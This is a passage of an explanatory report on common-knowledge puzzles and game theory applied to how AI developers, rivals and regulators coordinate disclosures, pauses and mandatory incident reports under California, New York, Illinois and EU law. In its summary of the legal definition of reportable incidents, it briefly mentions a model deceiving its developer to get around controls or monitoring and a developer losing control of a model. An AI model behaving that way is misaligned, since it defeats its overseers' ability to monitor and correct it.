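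Developers could use the same device. Suppose two of them exchange all-clear emails every day, and each suspends a risky feature and stops sending if the other's email does not arrive. A developer with a serious finding would suspend its own feature and withhold its email, and the other would follow a day later. A lost email could not prevent this, because it has the same effect as a withheld one. But it would also make both companies suspend the feature when neither had a finding, so they would have to decide whether the protection is worth the false alarms.

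### Acting as if everyone already knew

A party can also act before either the weaker or the stronger state exists. The developer that sent the undated notice did this by treating the notice as common knowledge as soon as it was sent. That belief could be false for up to a day. Halpern and Moses call such a period in a database a "window of vulnerability", and they ask when such a false belief is safe to hold.

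Their answer is a condition they call internal knowledge consistency. A rule that determines what each party believes from its history is internally knowledge consistent if there is some set of runs in which these beliefs are always true, and every history a party could have in any run also occurs in a run in that set. No party then ever observes anything that contradicts its beliefs. For the muddy children, the set contains the runs in which both take in their father's words at the same instant. A child who cannot detect a difference of a few milliseconds will never have reason to think it is in a run outside this set.

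For the developer's notice, the set contains the runs in which the regulator reads it immediately. If the two have no other contact, neither will observe anything that rules out immediate reading, since the regulator cannot tell when the developer sent the notice and the developer cannot tell when the regulator read it. If the developer telephones on Monday afternoon and learns that the official has not yet seen the notice, the developer's history is impossible in those runs, and its belief is no longer safe. Halpern and Moses mention protocols in which no message ever arrives out of phase as another safe case. A disclosure scheme could come close to this by forbidding recipients to discuss a bulletin with anyone until the deadline for reading it has passed.

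But a false belief can do harm even if nobody ever contradicts it. Two developers might suspend a feature an hour apart, each believing they did so together, and never find out otherwise. Attackers would still have had an extra hour to use the feature on the second developer's model. The parties should therefore also check the plan against the real delays, as Fagin and colleagues propose.

### Knowledge tied to each party's own event

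In the paper where they treat the theorem as a fault in the definition, Gonczarowski and Moses remove the reference to a shared moment from common knowledge, rather than allowing a margin of time. Traditionally, common knowledge means that the sender knows *now* that the receiver knows *now*, and so on. Under their definition, the sender knows, as she sends a message, that the receiver knows, as he receives it, that the sender knew, as she sent it, and so on without end. They simply call this common knowledge, but the name event-based common knowledge distinguishes it from the traditional kind.

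Event-based common knowledge is defined by assigning each party i an event ψᵢ that i always notices when it happens, such as sending or reading a notice. Party i knows φ at its event if ψᵢ happens at some time in the run and i knows φ whenever it does. Everyone knows φ at their events if each party does. Event-based common knowledge of φ means that everyone knows φ at their events, everyone knows at their events that this is so, and so on at every level. It holds for a whole run or not at all, so it has no single starting moment, and each party has the relevant knowledge when its own event happens. In settings where knowledge does not change over time, it is the same as traditional common knowledge.

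Their example is a note that a carrier pigeon takes from one city to another in seven to eight hours. If pigeons always arrive, the note is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the bird and the receiver as it lands. They also apply the definition to the film *Back to the Future Part II*, in which Western Union delivers a letter 70 years after a time traveller sent it. The sender and the recipient share common knowledge of what the letter says, even though the sender died decades before it was delivered.

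This state also has an induction rule. If φ implies that each party's event happens and that each party knows φ when it does, then φ implies event-based common knowledge of φ. Let φ be the fact that the sender releases a pigeon with this note at some time. She knows φ when she releases the bird. The bird always arrives, and the receiver knows φ then. The rule's conditions are met, so φ implies event-based common knowledge of φ.

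Gonczarowski and Moses replace simultaneity with what they call co-occurrence, which means that in every possible run either all the parties' events happen, perhaps at very different times, or none do. Suppose one of the events ensures that φ is true, as sending a note ensures that someone sent it. Theorem 3 then states that the events co-occur if and only if φ is event-based common knowledge whenever any of them happens.

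Fagin and colleagues had already defined co-occurrence in 1996, under the name of eventual coordination. Timestamped common knowledge is the special case in which each party's event is its clock showing T. One can now choose any events and include their deadlines in what the parties know, which matters when two generals want to attack at sundown.

Around noon, one of the generals learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to the other. The emissary is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours. Each army needs at least an hour to prepare, and the generals want to avoid both preparing for an attack that does not happen and attacking alone. They have no accurate clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown. Traditional common knowledge that conditions are good does not arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But the first general can start preparing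 when she sends the emissary, and the second can start when the emissary arrives. They have event-based common knowledge that both moments come early enough to prepare.

Gonczarowski and Moses extend this to a family of games with 100 periods, in which the first general must commit by period 49 and the second by period 99. If a failed attack is infinitely bad, the best that the generals can do in any of these games is to commit as soon as they share event-based common knowledge that conditions are good and that both their events come before the deadlines. How they do so depends on the channel:

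- In one game, messages take 50 or 51 periods. The first general commits while the second still knows nothing, which is safe because the message is certain to arrive before period 99.
- In another, the first general's messages may take anything from 1 to 100 periods, but replies take only two or three. Here the second general commits only if the message arrives early enough for a reply to get back by period 49, and the first waits for this reply.

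Event-based common knowledge, despite its permissive definition, keeps a useful property of common knowledge. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If their current estimates for some event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. No finite level of knowledge guarantees this, but Gonczarowski and Moses show that event-based common knowledge does, provided the meaning of the question does not change with time. If one person writes on Monday that it is certainly raining today and the other reads this on a sunny Tuesday, their estimates for "rain today" can differ.

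### What this changes for staged disclosure

In the earlier example, a developer writes to a regulator at noon on Monday and to a rival at noon on Wednesday, and everyone is sure to read such notices within a day. If a researcher will publish the dangerous prompt at noon on Friday, and the developer, regulator and rival each need one full day to prepare, the rival still has enough time because it will have read its notice by noon on Thursday.

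Even with a shared clock, traditional common knowledge is not possible until noon on Thursday. Under the event-based definition, the three parties have common knowledge that they can all be ready in time, but each has it at a different event: the developer when it sends the first notice, the regulator when it reads its own, and the rival when it reads the last one. The developer can therefore take a costly step on Monday that makes sense only if the others will be ready, two days before the rival hears anything. It could not take that step if it planned to write to the rival on Wednesday evening, because the rival might not read the notice until Thursday evening, too late to be ready.

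Staging works this way only if the developer is bound to send the second notice. If its lawyers can still stop Wednesday's letter, then in some possible run the regulator reads its notice and the rival never receives one. The events therefore do not co-occur, and the three parties have no common knowledge even if the letter is sent. As before, each notice must also name the other recipients.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) independently reached a similar view of action in sequence in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*. In their example, General Y is too weak to defeat the enemy and has to move on. She lays traps and leaves a soldier behind to inform General Z, who is due at noon the next day. At 11:30 that day, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives at noon and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The generals win together, although they never both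 believed in the plan at the same time.

They had action-stamped common belief, meaning that each, when acting, believed that the other would do their part and would hold the matching belief when doing it. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that a group has this belief exactly when nobody in it acts without believing that all the others will do their part. So if a developer withdraws a model on Monday and starts to doubt on Tuesday that its rival will follow, the doubt does not spoil the plan as long as the developer does not put the model back. Their definition also allows the group to change, as when firefighters keep arriving at a fire, so it could apply to a disclosure scheme that new developers join while a notice is still circulating.

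They also show that insisting on the traditional standard can cause needless delay. In their example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and brace it in a way that makes leaving more dangerous until a robot has removed the roof. The rescuers expect the robot in two to three hours, but it takes almost eight. A robot programmed to join only plans that are common belief would not take part, because the rescuers might have given up on it by then. Everyone would then have to wait a week for heavier machinery, although the original plan would still work.

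### What remains out of reach

The event-based definition also fails when a notice may never arrive, because sending it and reading it then do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a shortcoming. In their view, the parties also lose the benefits of common knowledge when messages can be lost, so a state that still held should not be called common knowledge. They recommend probabilistic versions for such cases.

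Guaranteeing a simultaneous switch is still no easier than before. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that actions that must happen at the same instant still require ordinary common belief. The two generals can attack together at sundown only because both see the sun go down. Staged notices can prepare developers to shut down a service at the same moment, but the developers still need a shared signal for the shutdown.

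The original theorem also stands, and *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) proves it again independently for systems with no common timing. The paper also counts how many layers of synchronisation a task needs. Anything that is already common knowledge among the parties reduces that number. For instance, a standard model of parallel computing needs one fewer layer because it assumes that the list of participants is common knowledge from the start. This is a reason to settle the membership of a disclosure scheme before there is anything to disclose.

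Some philosophers respond to the puzzle by giving common knowledge a smaller role. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts that ordinary people may never have it and reserves it for ideally rational people, whose behaviour does not predict ours. *Uncommon Knowledge*, a dissertation, argues that it matters little in explaining social behaviour. If so, cooperation between companies and agencies is not evidence that they have common knowledge or need it.

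*Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses the philosopher Harvey Lederman's case in which timing plays no part. Two players, Roman and Columba, can both see a toy sailboat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, and anyone who presses without winning pays $100. Both can judge height only to within a margin of error, say 10 centimetres. For all Roman knows, the mast looks 290 centimetres tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 280 centimetres tall to him, and after 20 such steps the height reaches 100 centimetres. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, although anyone can see that it is. Because nothing in the case changes over time, the event-based definition gives the same answer as the traditional one.

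Bozdag and Roy suggest that such a fact is public because it meets a different condition, which David Lewis described in 1969. The players share a situation that gives each of them a reason to believe that the mast is taller, a reason to believe that the other has this reason, and so on without end. Someone can have a reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite, so the chain of doubts does not remove these reasons. Lewis's version is therefore not enough for a company that will act only when it is certain.

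Safety tests also have margins of error, so two developers could each measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task and find it far above an agreed limit without it being common knowledge that the model exceeds the limit. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to act when one of them formally declares that a model is over the limit. A declaration has no margin of error, so a dated notice or bulletin can make it as widely known as the channel allows.

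## Which responses need common knowledge, and when high probability is enough

How much developers need to know about one another depends on how they plan to respond to a risk finding. Some responses are worthwhile whatever other developers do, while others are worthwhile only if another developer has acted or is about to.

| Response | Example | What a party needs before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing one's own model | Adding a filter that blocks a dangerous prompt | Knowledge of the finding |
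| Acting in sequence | Publishing the prompt after every developer has blocked it | Knowledge that the previous step is done |
| Stopping together, when stopping alone is costly | Suspending a feature in the hope that a rival does too | Enough confidence that the other will stop |
| Stopping together, when each gains by carrying on | Suspending a profitable model while a rival could take its customers | A penalty large enough to cancel the gain |

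### Repairs and sequences

A developer that adds a filter to its own model benefits even if no rival does the same. It also doesn't need to be certain that the flaw is real. If the filter costs $1 million and the flaw could cost the company $50 million, the filter is worth adding when the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 2%. The company still has a reason to tell its rivals, because an attacker it turns away can try their models, but it can add the filter without waiting for them.

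Responses that must happen in sequence need a little more. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a prompt once three developers have blocked it. She needs confirmation from each developer, but they don't need to know anything about one another. If a confirmation gets lost, she waits and asks again, which delays publication but exposes nobody. Waiting is safe because only she can do harm by acting early, and she acts last. The generals couldn't wait safely, because either could ruin the plan by acting without the other.

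Longer sequences need more levels of knowledge, but always a finite number. Suppose a developer repairs its model, an evaluator then tests the repair, and a regulator lifts a restriction after reading the evaluator's report. If everyone follows this order, the regulator knows that the evaluator knew of the repair. Each party learns what it needs to know from the message it receives before acting.

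### How confident a company must be to stop

Suppose two developers sell a feature that attackers are abusing. If both suspend it, the attacks end and each developer gains M. If only one does, the attackers move to the other model, and the developer that stopped loses L in business. A developer that carries on gains and loses nothing. Let q be the chance that the other developer suspends the feature. Suspending it is then worth, on average,

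qM − (1 − q)L.

This is positive when q exceeds L/(L + M). With M at $10 million and L at $20 million, a developer should suspend the feature if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance has to be above 90%. The threshold reaches 100% only if the loss is infinite, which is in effect what the coordinated attack problem assumes by forbidding any risk of attacking alone.

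The threshold applies to the chance that everyone whose help is needed will act. If four rivals must all suspend the feature, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is only about 66%.

A developer can also lower the threshold by suspending for one day, which costs less than suspending without an end date. If that cuts L from $20 million to $5 million and leaves M unchanged, a one-in-three chance that the other developer will also suspend is enough. The developers could begin with a short suspension and extend it when each has seen the other stop.

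### When a company gains from its rival's restraint

If one developer suspends and its rival carries on, some of the first developer's customers would realistically move to the rival, a gain the formula left out. If that gain is T, the threshold becomes L/(L + M − T). With the same L and M, it rises from 67% to 80% when T is $5 million, and to 100% when T is $10 million.

Above that point, no amount of confidence is enough. Suppose T is $20 million. If the rival suspends the feature, a company earns $20 million by carrying on and $10 million by suspending too. If the rival carries on, the company earns nothing by carrying on and loses $20 million by suspending. Each company does better by carrying on whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both suspended than if both carried on. Even with common knowledge of the finding, the payoffs and each other's reasoning, they would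 carry on.

A regulator can change this by ordering both companies to stop and fining any that doesn't. With a fine of $15 million, stopping is worthwhile if the rival's chance of stopping is above one half, so confidence that the rival will stop matters again. With a fine above $20 million, stopping is worthwhile even if the rival continues. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the fines would have to be twice as large. Disclosure helps enforcement mainly by creating proof, since a company that has confirmed receiving notice of a finding cannot easily plead ignorance of it.

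People who argue publicly about AI pauses often don't specify which of these two situations the companies are in. A company that says "We would stop if the others did" belongs in the third row of the table if it is sincere and the fourth if it is not, and it has an obvious motive to appear sincere.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that exchanging more messages can hurt, even though better information about the other party ought to help in the third row's case. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) presents a version of Rubinstein's electronic mail game that fits two developers well.

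Two developers must each decide whether to withdraw a model, and there is a 50% chance of a serious finding. A developer that doesn't withdraw always gets 0. If there is no finding, a developer that withdraws loses 2, whatever the other does. If there is a finding, each developer gains 1 if both withdraw, but a developer that withdraws alone loses 2. Only the first developer learns directly whether there is a finding. If there is, its computer automatically sends a message to the second developer's computer, and each computer then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually ends. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to withdraw.

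When there is a finding, the computers send 100 messages on average before they stop. One would expect that to be plenty. But consider each possible count in turn:

- A second developer that has received nothing thinks it about 99% likely that there is no finding, so it carries on.
- A first developer that has sent one message and received no answer knows that one of two things happened. Either its message got lost, which had a chance of 1%, or the message arrived and the answer got lost, which had a chance of 0.99%. The chance that its own message got lost is therefore 1/1.99, or 50.25%. In that case the second developer has heard nothing and will carry on. So the chance that the second developer withdraws is at most 49.75%, well below the threshold of two in three, and the first developer carries on too.
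- A second developer that has sent one answer and heard nothing more faces the same odds. If its answer got lost, the first developer is in the position just described and will carry on. So the second developer carries on as well.

The same step works for every later message count, so neither developer withdraws even after 100 messages. Every exchange ends when a message fails to arrive, and a sender that gets no reply cannot tell whether its own message or the reply failed. Even if the channel delivers 99% of messages, the two possibilities are about equally likely.

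The argument depends on how large L, the loss from acting alone, is relative to M. If L were 1 and M were 2, the threshold would be one in three. The first developer could then withdraw after sending its first message, and the second could withdraw on receiving it. Long chains of acknowledgement fail when L exceeds M, which seems more likely for a company that would lose customers to its rivals.

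The developers can also do better by planning fewer messages. Suppose they agree that the computers will stop after a fixed number. The sender of the final message expects no answer, so it learns nothing from silence and is 99% confident that the message arrived. Everyone who expects an answer still has to wait for it. So at best, both developers withdraw when every planned message arrives.

| Planned number of messages | Chance that both withdraw when there is a finding |
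|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 0% |

Holding several smaller meetings may not solve the problem. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) extends Rubinstein's conclusion to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. So a developer that arranges a call with two rivals, and then another with one of those rivals and a regulator, may still fail to bring about a joint withdrawal.

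### Why one reliable broadcast is enough

Common p-belief, a concept from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), separates helpful messages from unhelpful ones. A fact is common p-belief when everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives that state of belief a probability of at least p, and so on. As with common knowledge, there is a shorter test. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has occurred and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event occurs.

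Suppose a clearinghouse sends the same bulletin to two developers, names both as recipients and asks for no answer. Each copy has an independent 99% chance of arriving. Whenever both copies arrive, each developer has its own and gives the other's arrival a probability of 99%, so the event that both arrive is 0.99-evident. Each also knows of the finding, which is therefore common 0.99-belief. If the plan is to withdraw on receipt, each developer's confidence that the other will withdraw is well above the threshold of two in three. With five recipients, each can be about 96% confident that the other four have the bulletin.

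The two developers in this example have only mutual knowledge. They have not reached level two, because neither knows that the other received the bulletin. The developers who exchanged 100 messages reached dozens of levels of knowledge, but the finding was never common p-belief between them for any p above 49.75%. The event that at least a given number of messages arrived is not evident above that threshold, because when exactly that many have arrived, the sender of the last one thinks it slightly more likely than not that it got lost. The number of levels is therefore a poor guide to whether a company that can bear some risk can safely act.

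*Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on joint music-making, gives the general result that common p-belief with p close to 1 supports nearly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Carrying on despite the bulletin is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to ignore the bulletin should ignore it too. So the bulletin makes joint withdrawal possible, but the developers still need a prior understanding that they should both withdraw when it is issued.

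Acknowledgements can be useful if they go to the clearinghouse, which can telephone anyone who has not replied. This might raise the chance of delivery from 99% to 99.9%. Developers lose this advantage if each waits to hear that the others have replied before acting, because the joint withdrawal then depends on those extra messages arriving too.

Common p-belief also works with notices that arrive at different times. The generals needed event-based common knowledge when failure was infinitely bad. Gonczarowski and Moses add that common p-belief can replace it when the losses are finite, with each party's belief again tied to its own event. They also contrast their video meeting, where people can behave after a few seconds as if they had common knowledge of what was said at the start, with the electronic mail game, where people cannot.

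### What the two puzzles assume about the players

Few people would accept the conclusion of Rubinstein's argument, and Rubinstein also found it highly counterintuitive. Lederman imagines generals who return to court and tell the Queen that the seventeen messages they exchanged were too few. Lederman thinks attacking after several messages can be perfectly sensible, and concludes that something must be wrong with the models that rule it out.

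The proof for the generals assumes that a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will. It also assumes that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality, meaning that each believes the other is rational, believes the other believes this about him, and so on without end. Lederman shows that if this second assumption fails at any level, however high, rational generals can attack without common belief that they will both attack.

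A little doubt about the other side's caution can spread. Lederman imagines generals who have never met, each of whom thinks the other may be a fanatic who will attack regardless. A general facing a likely fanatic has good reason to attack. So does a general who thinks the other takes him for a likely fanatic, and the same reasoning extends through any number of further beliefs about what the other believes.

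In Lederman's model of the electronic mail game, each message has a 10% chance of being lost. Suppose the second developer has received one message and answered it. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the first developer is a rash type that withdraws after sending one message, and a 40% chance that it is a more careful type that waits until it has sent two. The careful type will have sent two if the answer arrived, which has a chance of about 47%. The total chance that the first developer withdraws is therefore about 79%. This is above the two-in-three threshold for withdrawing, so a perfectly rational second developer withdraws.

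One reply is that the original results still hold for players who have common belief in rationality. Lederman accepts this but sees no paradox in it, since two people can be rational without having common belief that they are. This seems right, and it weakens any claim that companies must have common knowledge before they can reasonably stop together. But it doesn't make stopping safe, because a company can misjudge what the others will do, just as a general loses the battle if he attacks in the mistaken belief that his colleague is rash enough to join him.

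The model does suggest a use for unconditional commitments. A developer that has promised to suspend an AI model after a certain finding, whatever its rivals do, acts like the fanatic without being irrational. A rival that thinks the developer will probably keep its promise has a reason to stop after a single notice, and a third company that expects the rival to stop has a reason to stop too.

### How people act on private, shared and common knowledge

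In 2014, Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from knowledge with only a few levels. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers in a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs. Making hot dogs was worthwhile for the butcher only when their price was high enough.

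The researchers varied how the players learned that conditions were good:

- **Private knowledge:** a player heard the news from a messenger but did not know what the partner had heard.
- **Secondary knowledge:** the player also knew that the partner had heard.
- **Tertiary knowledge:** the player also knew that the partner knew that the player had heard.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

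Thomas told the Harvard Gazette, in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly different rounded figures of about 10%, just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge, and about 90%. In both sets, the common knowledge created by the loudspeaker made a large difference, while moving from secondary to tertiary knowledge made very little.

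These players do not seem to have worked out a threshold like L/(L + M). Thomas said that only about 15% cooperated on private knowledge, even when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of people involved, so the formula works better as advice than as a prediction. Executives may be more willing to stop after a joint announcement than after several private letters, even if they would estimate a rival's behavior the same way in both cases. But the participants were playing an online game for modest sums, and companies with lawyers and risk committees may calculate more carefully.

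The experimenters also told the players exactly who knew what. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) examines what people do when they must work this out themselves. In its game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, but otherwise both should go to their offices. A penalty for making different choices could be 921 times the smallest penalty for meeting in the canteen.

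Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to consider that the colleague may come at 9:00 and go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to consider that the colleague may come at 8:50 and reason this way. The argument continues backwards to the earliest arrival, so the pair can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to their offices. In the main experiment, with 680 online participants, a pair who did this for all ten rounds with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each of their initial $10.

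The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. Most people went to the canteen when they arrived before about 8:50, and those who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that their colleague would do the same. Students on two artificial intelligence courses did better but made the same kind of mistake. In one class 18% lost everything, and in the other 31% did, compared with 53% of the online players.

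Bolander and colleagues call this the curse of shared knowledge. Going to the canteen can still be the right choice, for example when someone arrives at 8:30 and expects the colleague to go there at 8:40. The losses came near the cut-off, where two people with almost the same information chose differently. Developers could have the same problem if they plan to stop when a test score passes some limit but measure the score separately and get slightly different results.

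People also tend to assume too much about what others know. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants read about two characters who learned of an event, such as a car crash. When both characters saw it in each other's presence, 63% of participants correctly judged that beliefs about each other's beliefs were justified to any depth. But 23% wrongly made the same judgement when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. An official who receives a confidential notice could make that error about the developers, so it would help if the notice listed who had not been told as well as who had.

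### Proposals to pause together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for the most demanding responses in the table. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. They would resume only after someone had analysed the capability and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

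Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pausing scheme, which differ mainly in what makes each company confident that the others will pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all contract with one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. The second and third could work if each company wants to pause as long as the others do. If companies would rather carry on while their rivals pause, the agreement needs penalties, such as those in a binding contract. The scheme has no monitoring or enforcement by default, but Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes and outside bodies with powers to inspect documents and interview staff.

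Alaga and Schuett also list three ways for a company to notify other developers. It could email them directly, announce the finding publicly or tell a third party that tells everyone else. Separate emails would each have to name the other recipients. A public announcement would make every company confident that the others had heard, but it would have to leave out anything that could help an attacker. An auditor could achieve the same result privately by sending one notice to all its clients. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party might also ease the antitrust problems of direct contact between competitors.

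None of these channels would settle whether the finding is serious. Alaga and Schuett report a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett leave open which test results count as sufficiently dangerous and which other models are similar enough that they should be paused too. Two companies could have common knowledge that a model failed a test while one of them doubted the test or thought its own model was different. Aumann's theorem about agreeing to disagree doesn't rule this out, because common knowledge of a report doesn't make the companies' estimates of the risk common knowledge.

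Even companies that agree on the risk may be unsure what the others will do about it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 99% chance that its rival has read the report, an 80% chance that a rival that has read it will consider the risk serious, and an 80% chance that a rival that considers it serious will stop. The chance that the rival stops is then about 63%, which is below the threshold of two in three. Making certain that the rival has read the report would raise this only to 64%. A credible promise that raised the last figure from 80% to 90% would raise the overall chance to 71%, which is enough.

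The developers and their staff who called for coordination in 2026 have so far addressed only some of these doubts. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

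A public list like this makes it widely known that many people inside these companies want the option to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought its main value was in building shared awareness of the need for coordination, and he preferred that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. But the signers' comments also made their disagreements public. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

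A rival that reads these names and comments learns little about whether a particular company would stop after a particular finding. To estimate that, the rival would need to know which test result would make the company stop, how soon, and whether the company would wait for anyone else.

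## What governments learn from mandatory reports and early testing

Developers do not always choose who learns of a risk finding. California and the European Union already require them to report certain incidents to a public authority, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Governments can also find dangers by testing a model before its release, if the developer gives them access. Most of these channels run from one company to one government, so more parties learn of a finding but they learn little about one another.

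### What counts as a reportable incident

The three American laws share a definition, which first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
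- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

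The first three kinds of incident involve actual harm, and only the fourth can cover a near miss. If a developer's own testers found a prompt that made a model help plan a biological attack, and nobody had used it, the developer would not have to report it as an incident.

Findings like that reach governments more slowly. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of such models, normally every three months. It may redact the published summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A rival could therefore learn that a danger exists but not what it is. A flaw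 found a month after release may not appear in a published summary until the next version of the model.

### Four reporting duties

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
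| First report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after grounds for a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days after awareness, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must keep it confidential |
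| Officials may pass it to | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, state agencies | National authorities, and foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
| Later summary | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2028 | Yearly and anonymised, from January 2029 | None scheduled |

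California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but SB 53 sets no deadline and does not require the office to tell the developer when it has done so. Once an official reads the report, the office and the developer have mutual knowledge of the incident. They don't have level-two knowledge, where each knows that the other knows, because the developer can't tell that anyone has read the report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police force, within 24 hours.

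The office or the state's Attorney General may pass on a report after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They don't have to tell the developer when they do this, so the developer may not know who else has learned of the incident.

The state can also know more than a company realises. Members of the public can report incidents too, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks when they take serious concerns to the Attorney General. So a company might spend two weeks preparing a report on an incident officials have already heard about.

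New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe so, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off its decision. The state office that receives the reports may send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that isn't limited to New York or the United States. Telling the police within 24 hours does not replace the report to the office, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

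New York requires simultaneous disclosure in only one situation, when a developer follows a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. All three states may allow this if the federal rule is equivalent. In California and Illinois, the federal rule need not require any report to the state, which might then hear of an incident only if federal officials passed it on. In New York, the developer must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. The developer must first declare to the New York office that it is using the federal rule, so the office would know that federal authorities were due to receive the same report. Federal officials might not know about New York's copy, because the declaration goes only to New York.

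Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Many of its duties begin in 2028, but the section on incident reports in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has no delayed start date of its own. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Each can see from the law that the other should receive the same report.

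This still does not tell either authority when the other will have the report. The 72 hours run from the moment the developer had enough facts, but the report only has to give the date of the incident, so the Attorney General's staff can't tell from their copy whether the deadline for the agency's copy has passed. They are in much the same position as the regulator with the undated notice. A single dated email to both authorities would largely solve the problem.

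**European Union.** Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is optional, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the act.

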